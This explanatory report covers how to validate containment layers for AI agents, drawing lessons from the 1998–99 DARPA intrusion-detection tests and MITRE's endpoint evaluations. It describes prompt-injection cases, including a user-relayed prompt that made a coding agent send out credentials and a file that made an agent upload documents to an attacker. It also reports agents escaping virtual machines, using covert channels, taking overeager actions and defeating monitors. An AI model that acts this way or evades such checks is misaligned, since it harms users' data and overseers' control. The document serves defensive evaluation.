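# Validating Containment Layers for AI Agents Without a Shared Benchmark

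## What an enforcement layer does and what it means to validate one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, open web pages and call other programs, usually with the access rights of the person who started it. An enforcement layer is a mechanism that permits, blocks or stops those actions whatever the agent intends. It may be a few settings in the agent's own software, or it may run in a hypervisor, on a network gateway or on a separate processor. Organisations deploy enforcement layers because an agent can misread its task, take an unforeseen shortcut or obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). Training makes these failures rarer but does not rule them out.

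No accepted benchmark compares enforcement layers for agents, so validating one here means gathering other kinds of evidence about whether it works. What that evidence must show depends a good deal on where the layer sits.

### Following one download

Suppose a coding agent needs a software library. The model writes the command to install it as a line of text. The agent's program, which carries text between the model and its tools, reads the line and starts a package manager. The package manager makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a network connection. If this happens in a virtual machine, the kernel is the virtual machine's own, and the traffic leaves through a virtual network card supplied by the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host. The traffic then crosses a gateway and reaches the public registry that holds the package.

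A layer could check the download at any of these points. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, describes a check in the agent's program, where Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network. A check here can use both the user's request and the exact command. But people tire of being asked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Such a check also covers only the actions that the agent declares. If the agent writes a script that fetches the package, the check covers the launch of the script but not what the script does afterwards.

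A kernel check closes that gap, because a typed command and a script both need the same system call. On Linux, Codex uses two kernel-based mechanisms, bubblewrap and seccomp, to restrict the files, network and system calls a process can use. Network access is off by default. But the agent's code runs on the same kernel that does the checking, so a flaw in that kernel, or administrator rights over it, can undo the check.

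Moving the check to the host removes this dependence. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and puts the monitor outside it on the host. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same file and network operations. A gateway can also do the checking. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all internet traffic from the hosted version of Codex passes through a proxy. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, an operator can restrict traffic to a list of permitted domains, with a preset for common package registries, and to request methods meant for reading. Domain rules don't check contents, so a malicious package on an approved registry still gets through. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) goes further, passing all of the agent's network and storage operations through a second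 virtual machine. Each of the two machines runs in its own hardware-isolated environment.

"Outside the agent's software environment" therefore means that the layer runs where the agent's own code cannot execute. To apply the definition, one can imagine that the agent has full administrator rights inside its environment and list the controls that remain. Anthropic did this for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and found that two of the six main isolation mechanisms would survive, both enforced on the hypervisor side. The guest system enforces the other four. The definition concerns the code that the agent runs, so the software that drives the model can sit elsewhere. Anthropic later moved that software out of Cowork's virtual machine, left code execution inside, and judged the effect on security minimal.

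A monitor at the boundary can inspect only the traffic that crosses it, and Hempel and colleagues concede that theirs cannot trace data through an agent that deliberately encodes it.

### The reference monitor, the trusted computing base and the threat model

The usual yardstick for such mechanisms dates from 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. The central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

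- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can escape it.
- It must always be invoked. If the operator suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the period. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself was the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

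The same exercise works on current products, such as the firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's documentation says the firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not setup steps or servers that supply extra tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to agents. So the firewall checks a package download when the agent runs the command through that tool, but not when a connected tool server makes the same request, which fails the "always invoked" requirement. A rule written into the model's instructions does worse because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control. The paper calls placement outside the model necessary but not sufficient, since the check still has to cover every path.

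The label "reference monitor" is not evidence either. Hempel and colleagues use it for Kairos, but they assume that the host and monitor are correct rather than showing it.

The hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold are called the trusted computing base. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as the totality of mechanisms that enforce a security policy. For Kairos, it consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. Hempel and colleagues use a language model to decide doubtful cases but keep it out of the trusted base, because it reads untrusted text and an attacker might manipulate it. A mistake by the model can release only actions that the written policy had left open. It helps a buyer to know which parts of a trusted base are new. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp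 and gVisor (an established container sandbox) all held up across its products, but a proxy it had written itself failed.

A threat model states what the adversary can do and what the layer must protect. Anderson wanted designers to settle this first, and Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* adds that different uses, surroundings and threats lead to different models of a secure system. Two designs from late 2026 have different threat models. Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos against an attacker who knows the design and the policy and plants instructions in what the agent reads. They exclude covert channels (hidden ways to pass information) and escape from the isolation layer. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock in response to incidents in which agents escaped virtual machines or used covert channels. Even a perfect result for Kairos would not address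 the threats that motivated Airlock.

An attack can also come through the user, not just from the model or a stranger's web page. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, but blocking outgoing traffic to that address would have stopped the attack.

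### Four questions that validation can answer

The detection rate is the share of real attacks or violations that a layer flags or stops. For example, Anthropic reports that auto mode, a classifier that approves or refuses Claude Code's commands, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for.

Validating an enforcement layer includes checking that it lets legitimate work through. A false alarm is a legitimate action that the layer flags as a violation, which takes up a reviewer's time. A false block is a legitimate action that the layer stops, so the work doesn't get done. Both rates are fractions of legitimate actions, so neither can be inferred from the detection rate. For example, a layer that blocks everything detects every attack but is useless. Auto mode blocks about 0.4% of benign commands. If blocks were independent, about a third of tasks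 with 100 benign commands would be blocked at least once.

Kairos shows why a tester needs to measure benign task completion as well as attack success. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions among an agent's ordinary tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of benign tasks, against 82.7% with no defence. Kairos holds doubtful actions, lets the agent carry on with a staged copy, and decides whether to allow the actions once their consequences are visible. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused whatever the policy could not clear. Its attack success rate was the same within the noise, but the agent finished only 42.7% of benign tasks.

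*Has the operator switched it on and set it up correctly?* Codex has a proxy that limits which domains its commands can reach when they run on a user's own machine. The proxy is off by default, and a user who enables network access without it gets unrestricted outbound connections. By default, GitHub lets each repository decide whether to run the firewall. These settings are easy to check. Codex, for example, includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, so an operator can try a forbidden connection and see whether it fails. At OpenAI, administrators set the network policy and limit which sandbox modes staff can use, according to *Running Codex safely*.

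Wrong rules are harder to find than missing ones. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, notes that correct enforcement depends on correct policy settings as well as correct mechanisms. In Cowork, for example, the list of approved destinations had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The proxy, working correctly, found the destination on the list and let the data through. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting everything that anyone can do through it.

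This kind of mistake does not look rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and searched for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

*Does the layer hold against an adaptive adversary,* one that changes its behaviour in response to the defence? Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the rise, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once almost 10% of the time. These figures measure a model's resistance, but an enforcement layer's results would also be hard to interpret without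 the number of attempts.

The choice of attacker matters too. Every isolation and access-control paper in Rashidi's review reports results against attacks that its own authors constructed. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) calls for testing barriers against the agents they are meant to contain, a much more demanding standard that requires new tests for each new model. Even then, passing doesn't prove that a barrier is secure. Anderson said that the "tiger teams" the military hired to break into its computers could reveal flaws, but that when a team failed, the security of the system was unknown.

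### What a shared benchmark would supply

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed task, dataset, protocol and metric for comparison. A benchmark for enforcement layers would need shared tasks, with permitted downloads and forbidden transfers in known proportions. It would also need shared scoring rules, so that everyone agrees whether an alert counts as a stop, and shared test conditions, such as the agent's model, its privileges and the number of attempts.

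Without these, published figures are hard to compare. Rashidi reports that Agent-Sentry, a system that compares an agent's actions with a record of normal ones, stops 94.3% of successful injections and passes 95.1% of benign runs. Kairos cuts the attack rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, which is also a reduction of about 94%. But Agent-Sentry's figure covers a second benchmark besides AgentDojo, and Kairos's is a difference between two attack rates, so the match probably means very little. Auto mode's 83% concerns unrequested actions, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

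Rashidi searched 39 papers for direct comparisons and found that none of the five on isolation or the six on access control had tested its mechanism against the other kind on a shared benchmark. Hempel and colleagues have since compared Kairos with several defences built into agent software on three benchmarks, but they excluded escape. SandboxEscapeBench comes closer to containment, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) observes that it measures how well agents exploit planted flaws, not how sound the sandbox is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists testable, comparable containment claims as an unmet need, and Anthropic has also called for shared benchmarks.

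The most systematic count of what benchmarks leave out comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*. They reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents, defined eight metrics that a production platform ought to meet, and checked ten existing benchmarks against them. Six metrics had no coverage at all:

- how often an agent uses tools beyond its declared scope
- how long recovery takes after a compromise
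- whether actions carry a verifiable record of their source
- whether a changed plan triggers fresh authorisation
- how complete the audit log is
- how quickly withdrawing a permission contains the agent

The benchmarks partly covered the other two. One touched on corrupted memory that persists between sessions, and three reported how much useful work an agent completes under a defence. The defences in the review had the same gap, with only two of twelve addressing containment at run time.

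This finding calls for caution because Chen and colleagues chose the eight metrics themselves, a single analyst did the coding, and the search ended in March 2026. Several of the ten benchmarks exist to measure prompt injection, so their omission of recovery times is unsurprising. Some of the metrics also cover a whole platform, not just its enforcement layer. Rashidi's count is better evidence for the narrower claim that nobody has compared containment mechanisms on equal terms. But Chen and colleagues add a reason the gap may last. Scoring an agent for exceeding its permissions requires a standard, machine-readable way to state them, and none of the ten benchmarks includes one.

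## Intrusion detection: the DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic or a computer's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In the late 1990s, intrusion detection was roughly where agent containment is now, with many competing designs and no common test. Researchers usually tried one system against a few attacks with little ordinary traffic, or had experts attack a network and kept the results confidential. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build a shared test. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier evaluation that compared many systems on a wide variety of attacks, measured false alarms on realistic traffic and produced reusable data. Critics later published detailed criticisms of the test, which makes it a useful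 case for anyone who hopes to benchmark enforcement layers.

### A simulated air force base

The Lincoln Laboratory team first considered recording a working network while attacking it, but that would have exposed private messages and might have stopped important services. They also considered removing the private information from recorded traffic and adding attacks afterwards, but someone would have had to check every email, file transfer and web session, and the spliced-in attacks might have left traces. So the team built a private network and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks.

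The network imitated a small air force base connected to the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to remote machines. Modified software made a few real computers look like thousands. For some of the emails, the team generated text with the same word-pair frequencies as a sample of roughly 10,000 real messages. The team copied the web pages from thousands of real sites. According to Lippmann and colleagues, the mix of services and its variation over the day resembled those on real bases. A recorder at the entrance to the base captured the traffic. The team also saved security logs from one of the three main target machines and copied the disks of all three every night.

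Over nine weeks the team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, in four categories:

- probes, which scan a network for weak points
- denial of service, which disrupts a machine or a service
- remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider without an account gains access to a machine
- user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights

Each type of attack took between a week and a month to prepare. The team had to get the attack working, automate it and confirm that it succeeded. They also added innocent traffic of the same kind, so that the use of an unusual service alone would not reveal the attack.

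Six research groups took part. They tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with every attack labelled. Each group then received two weeks of unlabelled data and returned a list of the connections it considered hostile, each with a confidence score. Lincoln gradually lowered the score threshold for each list, recording the share of attacks detected and the number of false alarms per day at each step. The resulting curve shows how many false alarms an operator must accept to reach a given detection rate. Lippmann and colleagues counted false alarms per day because they cared about workload. A single administrator can easily handle one a day, but hundreds a day make a system almost unusable, however many attacks it catches.

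### Known attacks and new ones

The best system in 1998 detected roughly 75% of the 120 attacks in the test data, with fewer than two false alarms a day. At ten false alarms a day, the top two systems in each attack category caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose type had appeared in the training data. For new types, the rate fell below 25% for denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. It stayed high for probes and user-to-root attacks, where the new types left much the same traces as the old ones.

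Some of the misses are hard to excuse. One new attack sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds, and almost every system missed it. Most systems also missed a variant of a known attack that differed from the training example mainly in file size. Lippmann and colleagues put the uncertainty at 12 to 18 percentage points (two standard deviations), so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better than another.

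The 1999 round concentrated on new attacks. Eight groups entered 18 systems, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory added Windows NT machines, attacks from inside the base and stealthy versions of the 1998 attacks. It also changed the training data. According to the laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn from clean traffic what is normal and then flag departures from it.

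Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best systems still did worse on new attacks, detecting 19% of them compared with 72% of old attacks run without disguise, at no more than ten false alarms a day. Ten of the 58 attack types were not detected by any system. The scoring was generous, because Lincoln judged each system only on attacks that its developers had said it should detect, and accepted alarms up to a minute early or late.

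The methods could have done better than 19%. Some systems missed an attack only because they did not monitor the network service it used, or because nobody had yet written a rule for it. A later analysis of the Windows attacks found that attack-specific rules could have caught all but two of them from the logs already collected, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day. But somebody has to know about an attack before writing a rule for it, so the low figure still fairly describes how a rule-based detector performs on the day a new attack appears.

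### McHugh's critique

McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, published the main criticism, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, in 2000. McHugh relied on the published record, which omitted many details.

The most serious objection concerns the background traffic. False alarms come entirely from innocent traffic, so a false alarm rate measured on synthetic traffic is informative only if detectors respond to that traffic as they would to real traffic. McHugh found no evidence that Lincoln had checked this. Real networks carry much odd but harmless data, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by badly written software, and there was no evidence in the record that the simulation included any. The simulated traffic also seemed far too light. McHugh sampled four days of training data and found average rates between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had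 hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Lincoln used similar numbers of attacks from each category, although probes were by far the most common in practice. The mix affects the overall detection rate. A detector that catches 90% of probes and 30% of remote-to-local attacks would score 60% on an even mix, but 84% if nine attacks in ten were probes. At a meeting, Lincoln's staff played down the overall detection rate, but McHugh reports that DARPA clearly wanted one number for comparing systems.

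McHugh's third complaint is about the unit of analysis, the piece of data on which a detector bases each decision. A false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to raise one. Those chances are innocent packets for a program that inspects packets one at a time, and innocent connections for a program that follows whole connections. Lincoln avoided choosing a unit by counting false alarms per day, but that count depends on how busy the network is. McHugh estimated that the same detectors might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on a network carrying megabits per second. Changing the timestamps in the data could produce any figure at all. The measure came from speech recognition, the Lincoln group's background, where a military customer had wanted to know how many alarms a listener could cope with.

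Enforcement layers have this problem too. The false block rates per system call, per tool call and per completed task are different numbers, and the rate per system call will usually look best.

McHugh did accept the finding that detectors are poor at catching new attacks, because it hardly depends on the background traffic or the scoring. For the same reason, McHugh thought researchers could have reached it with much less effort. Some participants complained that the evaluation had taken up a third to a half of their work.

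### A detector that reads one byte

McHugh had argued that the simulated traffic might bias the results. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed that it did by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". The detector reads one byte of each packet that opens a connection to the base. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm whenever a new value appears, unless one already appeared in the previous minute.

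Mahoney and Chan trained the detector on an attack-free week and ran it on the official test weeks. The best version read the third byte of the sender's network address. It found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, fewer than the 100 the rules allowed. The top four systems in the real evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

Then they mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and ran the test again. The same version detected nothing.

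The explanation is that the simulation used few outside addresses. In the attack-free weeks, only 29 different remote addresses opened connections to the base, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The university server had 24,924, and new ones kept arriving. An unfamiliar address was therefore a strong sign of an attacker in the simulation, whereas on a public web server it usually means a new visitor. Other details also gave attacks away. Packets carry a counter that drops by one at each router, and in many attacks its value was one lower than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to Lincoln having generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different physical machines.

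More serious detectors had also benefited. Mahoney and Chan tested five, including four of their own. One of theirs, LERAD, which learns rules about normal connections, detected 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data, with 100 false alarms allowed. They also judged whether each detection relied on something the attack required. The share of detections that did was 56% on the simulated data and 83% on the mixed data, so most of the lost detections had been made for the wrong reason.

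These results have limits. The real traffic came from one server and contained a few attacks of its own, and Mahoney and Chan call their criteria for a legitimate detection somewhat subjective. They also examined only the network recordings. The security logs may not have the same problem, because they came from real machines running real software.

Lincoln Laboratory took care to hide its attacks among similar innocent traffic, but they still stood out in ways that nobody had thought to check. A test of agent containment could easily go wrong in the same way, for example if one script produced all the forbidden transfers and another produced all the permitted ones. Mahoney and Chan's check takes little effort to repeat. Before designers trust a benchmark, they can run a very simple detector on it and see whether it scores well.

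### The organisers' case

The main purpose of the exercise was to expose weaknesses so that developers could work on them, much as DARPA's yearly evaluations had done for speech recognition. Lincoln's researchers had never presented it as a prediction of performance in the field. They used synthetic traffic so that anyone could use the data without exposing private information. By the time of the 1999 report, more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data. Lippmann and colleagues also argued that going without careful evaluation is dangerous too, since an organisation might install a detector and become less vigilant because of untested assumptions.

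They were open about many of the limits. In their 1999 report, they described the background traffic as low in volume and fairly constant in its mix, the network as simple and the scoring as lenient. They warned readers not to misinterpret the low false alarm rates and said they planned to check them on live traffic. The report did not mention that the simulation itself might reveal which traffic was an attack. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, a follow-up paper by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, still described both the traffic and the attacks as realistic, and introduced LARIAT, a new test bed designed to simplify such evaluations.

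The critics conceded part of this case. McHugh called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison and reported that several researchers credited it with much of their progress. Mahoney and Chan repaired the data rather than discarding it, because a new set of labelled attacks would have cost so much to make.

The finding that systems detected known attacks better than new ones still seems reliable. If the simulation made new attacks easier to spot, the true gap was probably wider than Lincoln measured. The false alarm figures are not reliable, and neither is any ranking of systems that depends on them.

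### From KDD Cup 99 to CICIDS2017

Researchers kept using the DARPA data after the evaluations ended. A data-mining conference turned part of the 1998 recordings into a contest, KDD Cup 99, in which 24 entrants sorted connections into attacks and normal traffic. The entrants did very well on what Lippmann and colleagues call a constrained task, and researchers went on testing new methods on the contest data for years. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) notes that the 1999 recordings were also widely used, even though they had known artefacts, and reports another artefact, an extreme variation in the traffic over time.

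Newer datasets replaced the old attacks but introduced new errors. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of traffic, again with simulated users. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined the raw recordings and found faults in how the dataset's makers had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections and labelled the result. Fixing these faults required rebuilding or relabelling more than 20% of the records. A detector that scored almost perfectly on the original version had therefore learned some of its errors as well as the attacks.

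Even with clean labels, a detector has to work on networks it has never seen. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained standard classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, using CICIDS2017, a 2018 successor and corrected versions of this kind of data. The classifiers were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same dataset, but mostly did about as well as chance on a different one. The datasets contain similar attacks and were built in the same way, so a real company network would presumably be harder still.

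### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, beginning with a medical example. Suppose a test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

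Let $I$ mean that an event belongs to an intrusion and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. The detection rate is $P(A \mid I)$, the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, and the false alarm rate is $P(A \mid \neg I)$, the probability of an alarm given an innocent event. But an operator looking at an alarm wants to know $P(I \mid A)$, the probability that the alarm is real.

The probability that an event is an intrusion *and* sets off an alarm equals $P(I) \cdot P(A \mid I)$. It also equals $P(A) \cdot P(I \mid A)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(A)$ gives Bayes' theorem:

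$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I) \cdot P(A \mid I)}{P(A)}$$

Every alarm comes either from an intrusion or from an innocent event, so $P(A)$ is the sum of those two cases:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I) \cdot P(A \mid I)}{P(I) \cdot P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I) \cdot P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. With a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000:

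$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00002 \times 0.7}{0.00002 \times 0.7 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.58$$

So about 58% of alarms are real. Counting events instead of records gives the same result. If ten records make one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. On an average day, the detector catches 1.4 of the hostile events and raises one false alarm, so 1.4 of its 2.4 alarms, or 58%, are real.

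Keeping everything else fixed and changing only the false alarm rate gives:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% |

Even at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and 1.4 real ones, so about 1.4% of its alarms are real. Catching every intrusion would raise that share only to about 2%.

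Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in the 2000 journal version, found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. The figure of two intrusions a day is also an assumption, as Axelsson says, and at a site with more attacks, a smaller share of the alarms would be false.

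DARPA's target was a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the last row of the table. McHugh pointed out that the target meant little until DARPA specified what the 0.1% was a percentage of. If a detector can safely rule out most packets with a quick check and applies its error-prone analysis only to the rest, a false alarm rate of 0.1% on those remaining packets may be tolerable.

The calculation also shows how much better the detectors looked in the DARPA tests than they would at a site with fewer attacks. The 1998 test data contained 120 attacks over ten days, or 12 a day. The best system caught about nine of them a day and raised at most two false alarms, so at least four alarms in five were real. At Axelsson's site, with two attacks a day, the same detector would produce 1.5 real alarms for every two false ones. Even this assumes that the detector would raise no more false alarms on real traffic,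 which Axelsson doubted because the developers had tuned their systems on training data very similar to the test data.

Published figures for agents also need to be read against a base rate. With the 83% detection rate and 0.4% false block rate of Anthropic's auto mode, about 17% of blocks would be justified if one command in 1,000 were overeager, and about 2% if one in 10,000 were. A wrongly blocked command may only require the agent to retry, so this could still be a reasonable trade-off, but nobody can judge it without an estimate of the base rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to analyse false positives as thoroughly as successful detections.

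### Why anomaly detectors rarely reach operation

Anomaly detection seemed well suited to catching new attacks because it doesn't need a rule for each one. In both DARPA evaluations, one anomaly detector did very well at spotting user-to-root attacks from a single machine's logs. Yet a decade later, in *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that researchers had published a great many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but operators hardly used any of them. They asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation and spam filtering but not in intrusion detection.

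Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the training data covers nearly everything normal. That coverage is very hard to achieve because network traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and site to site, even when nothing is wrong.

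Errors in intrusion detection are also unusually harmful. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. An alarm that only flags unusual traffic leaves the analyst to work out what happened and whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Closing it requires knowing what the site permits, since the same file transfer may be routine at a university and forbidden at a bank.

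They did not rule out machine learning for the job, but they advised researchers to pick a narrow task, state the threat model, and find out why a detector succeeds or fails instead of reporting only its scores. Checking why the one-byte detector succeeded would have exposed it at once.

The argument applies more to some enforcement layers than to others. A gateway that permits connections only to listed domains avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't have to recognise attacks, but it also blocks legitimate destinations that nobody listed. Agent-Sentry and other systems that rely on a record of normal actions face all of these difficulties. An agent given a new kind of task will behave in ways that the record does not contain, just as a public web server keeps receiving visitors from new addresses.

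## Endpoint monitoring: the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations

The detectors in the DARPA tests came from research groups. The commercial products that do similar work today are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems. An endpoint is a computer, such as a laptop or a server. An EDR product installs a sensor on each endpoint to record which processes start, which files they change and which network connections they open. The sensor sends these records to a central database, where software links events from many machines and raises alerts for human analysts. Many products can also block an action or stop a process.

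*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) describes EDR products as heavily rule-based and prone to false alarms. It also discusses how an intruder can tamper with the data that the sensors collect. This is possible because each sensor runs on the machine it monitors, so EDR is not a layer outside that machine. But testers of EDR and testers of agent containment share the problem that harmful activity can look like ordinary work. An attacker on an office computer, for example, often uses the same tools as the staff.

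The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has tested EDR products in public since 2018. Its ATT&CK Evaluations are probably the closest thing the security industry has had to an accepted benchmark, but several vendors could claim a perfect score on the same data. Participation peaked at about 30 vendors and had fallen to 11 by 2025.

### The 2025 round from start to finish

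The evaluations use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In each round, MITRE imitates one or more real attacker groups. One round used Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

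In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE divides the work. Analysts study public reports on the group and turn its habits into a scenario. A second team writes the attack tools and builds a network to attack. A third team works out what a product should be able to detect, and from which data. MITRE also publishes the infrastructure for the 2025 emulation, so outsiders can rebuild the test network.

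The imitation was fairly close. *Game of clones* (Thompson and McIntyre, 2025) compared the 2025 scenarios with published research on the two groups and found many detailed similarities, but also some oddities. For example, the attacker in the Mustang Panda scenario moved from the first infected computer straight to the server that manages the network's accounts, without first having to gain more rights. Thompson and McIntyre both work for Sophos, which took part and advertises its results, so they had some reason to find the test realistic.

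IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, from the German trade press, calls the evaluation an open-book test because MITRE announces months in advance which attacker group it will emulate, and vendors configure their products for it. A marketing employee at one security company has described a "MITRE mode", a set-up that nobody would use in normal operation.

MITRE then runs the attack from beginning to end. In 2025 it had 16 steps, divided into 90 sub-steps, of which 62 belonged to the Scattered Spider scenario and 28 to Mustang Panda. Each sub-step that MITRE could assess received one of four ratings for each product:

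- None: the product raised no alert.
- General: it flagged the activity as suspicious without explaining its purpose or method.
- Tactic: the alert also identified what the attacker was trying to achieve.
- Technique: the alert identified both the aim and the method.

Earlier rounds had another category, Telemetry, for activity that the product recorded but did not flag as malicious. Under the 2025 definitions that Sophos reproduces, such activity counts as None.

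Vendors may change their product's configuration during the evaluation, and MITRE labels detections that appear only afterwards. The labels separate evidence that the product finds an attack as first installed from evidence that the vendor can tune it to find an attack the vendor already knows about. The second kind is of little use to a buyer who has nobody to do the tuning.

The detection test lets the attack run to its end so that MITRE can rate every sub-step. In separate protection tests, the product may intervene, and MITRE records whether and when it stops the attack. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the 2025 round had seven protection tests, including one consisting only of harmless activity. MITRE dropped another, in which an attacker manipulated the trust between login systems, because the attack was too hard to tell apart from legitimate administration.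 Even with full control of the network and the script, MITRE could not always say which actions a product should have blocked. A benchmark for agents would need a written policy for each task to avoid this problem.

MITRE publishes results for every product and sub-step, but no overall score or ranking. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the exercise as a collaboration with each vendor rather than a competitive analysis.

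### How several vendors can all score 100%

Vendors do the competitive analysis themselves. On the day the 2025 results came out, CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection and 100% protection with no false positives. Sophos also advertises 100% detection. ESET emphasized other measures, such as blocking attacks at the first step and producing the fewest incidents and unnecessary alerts. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several companies highlighted perfect rates in particular categories.

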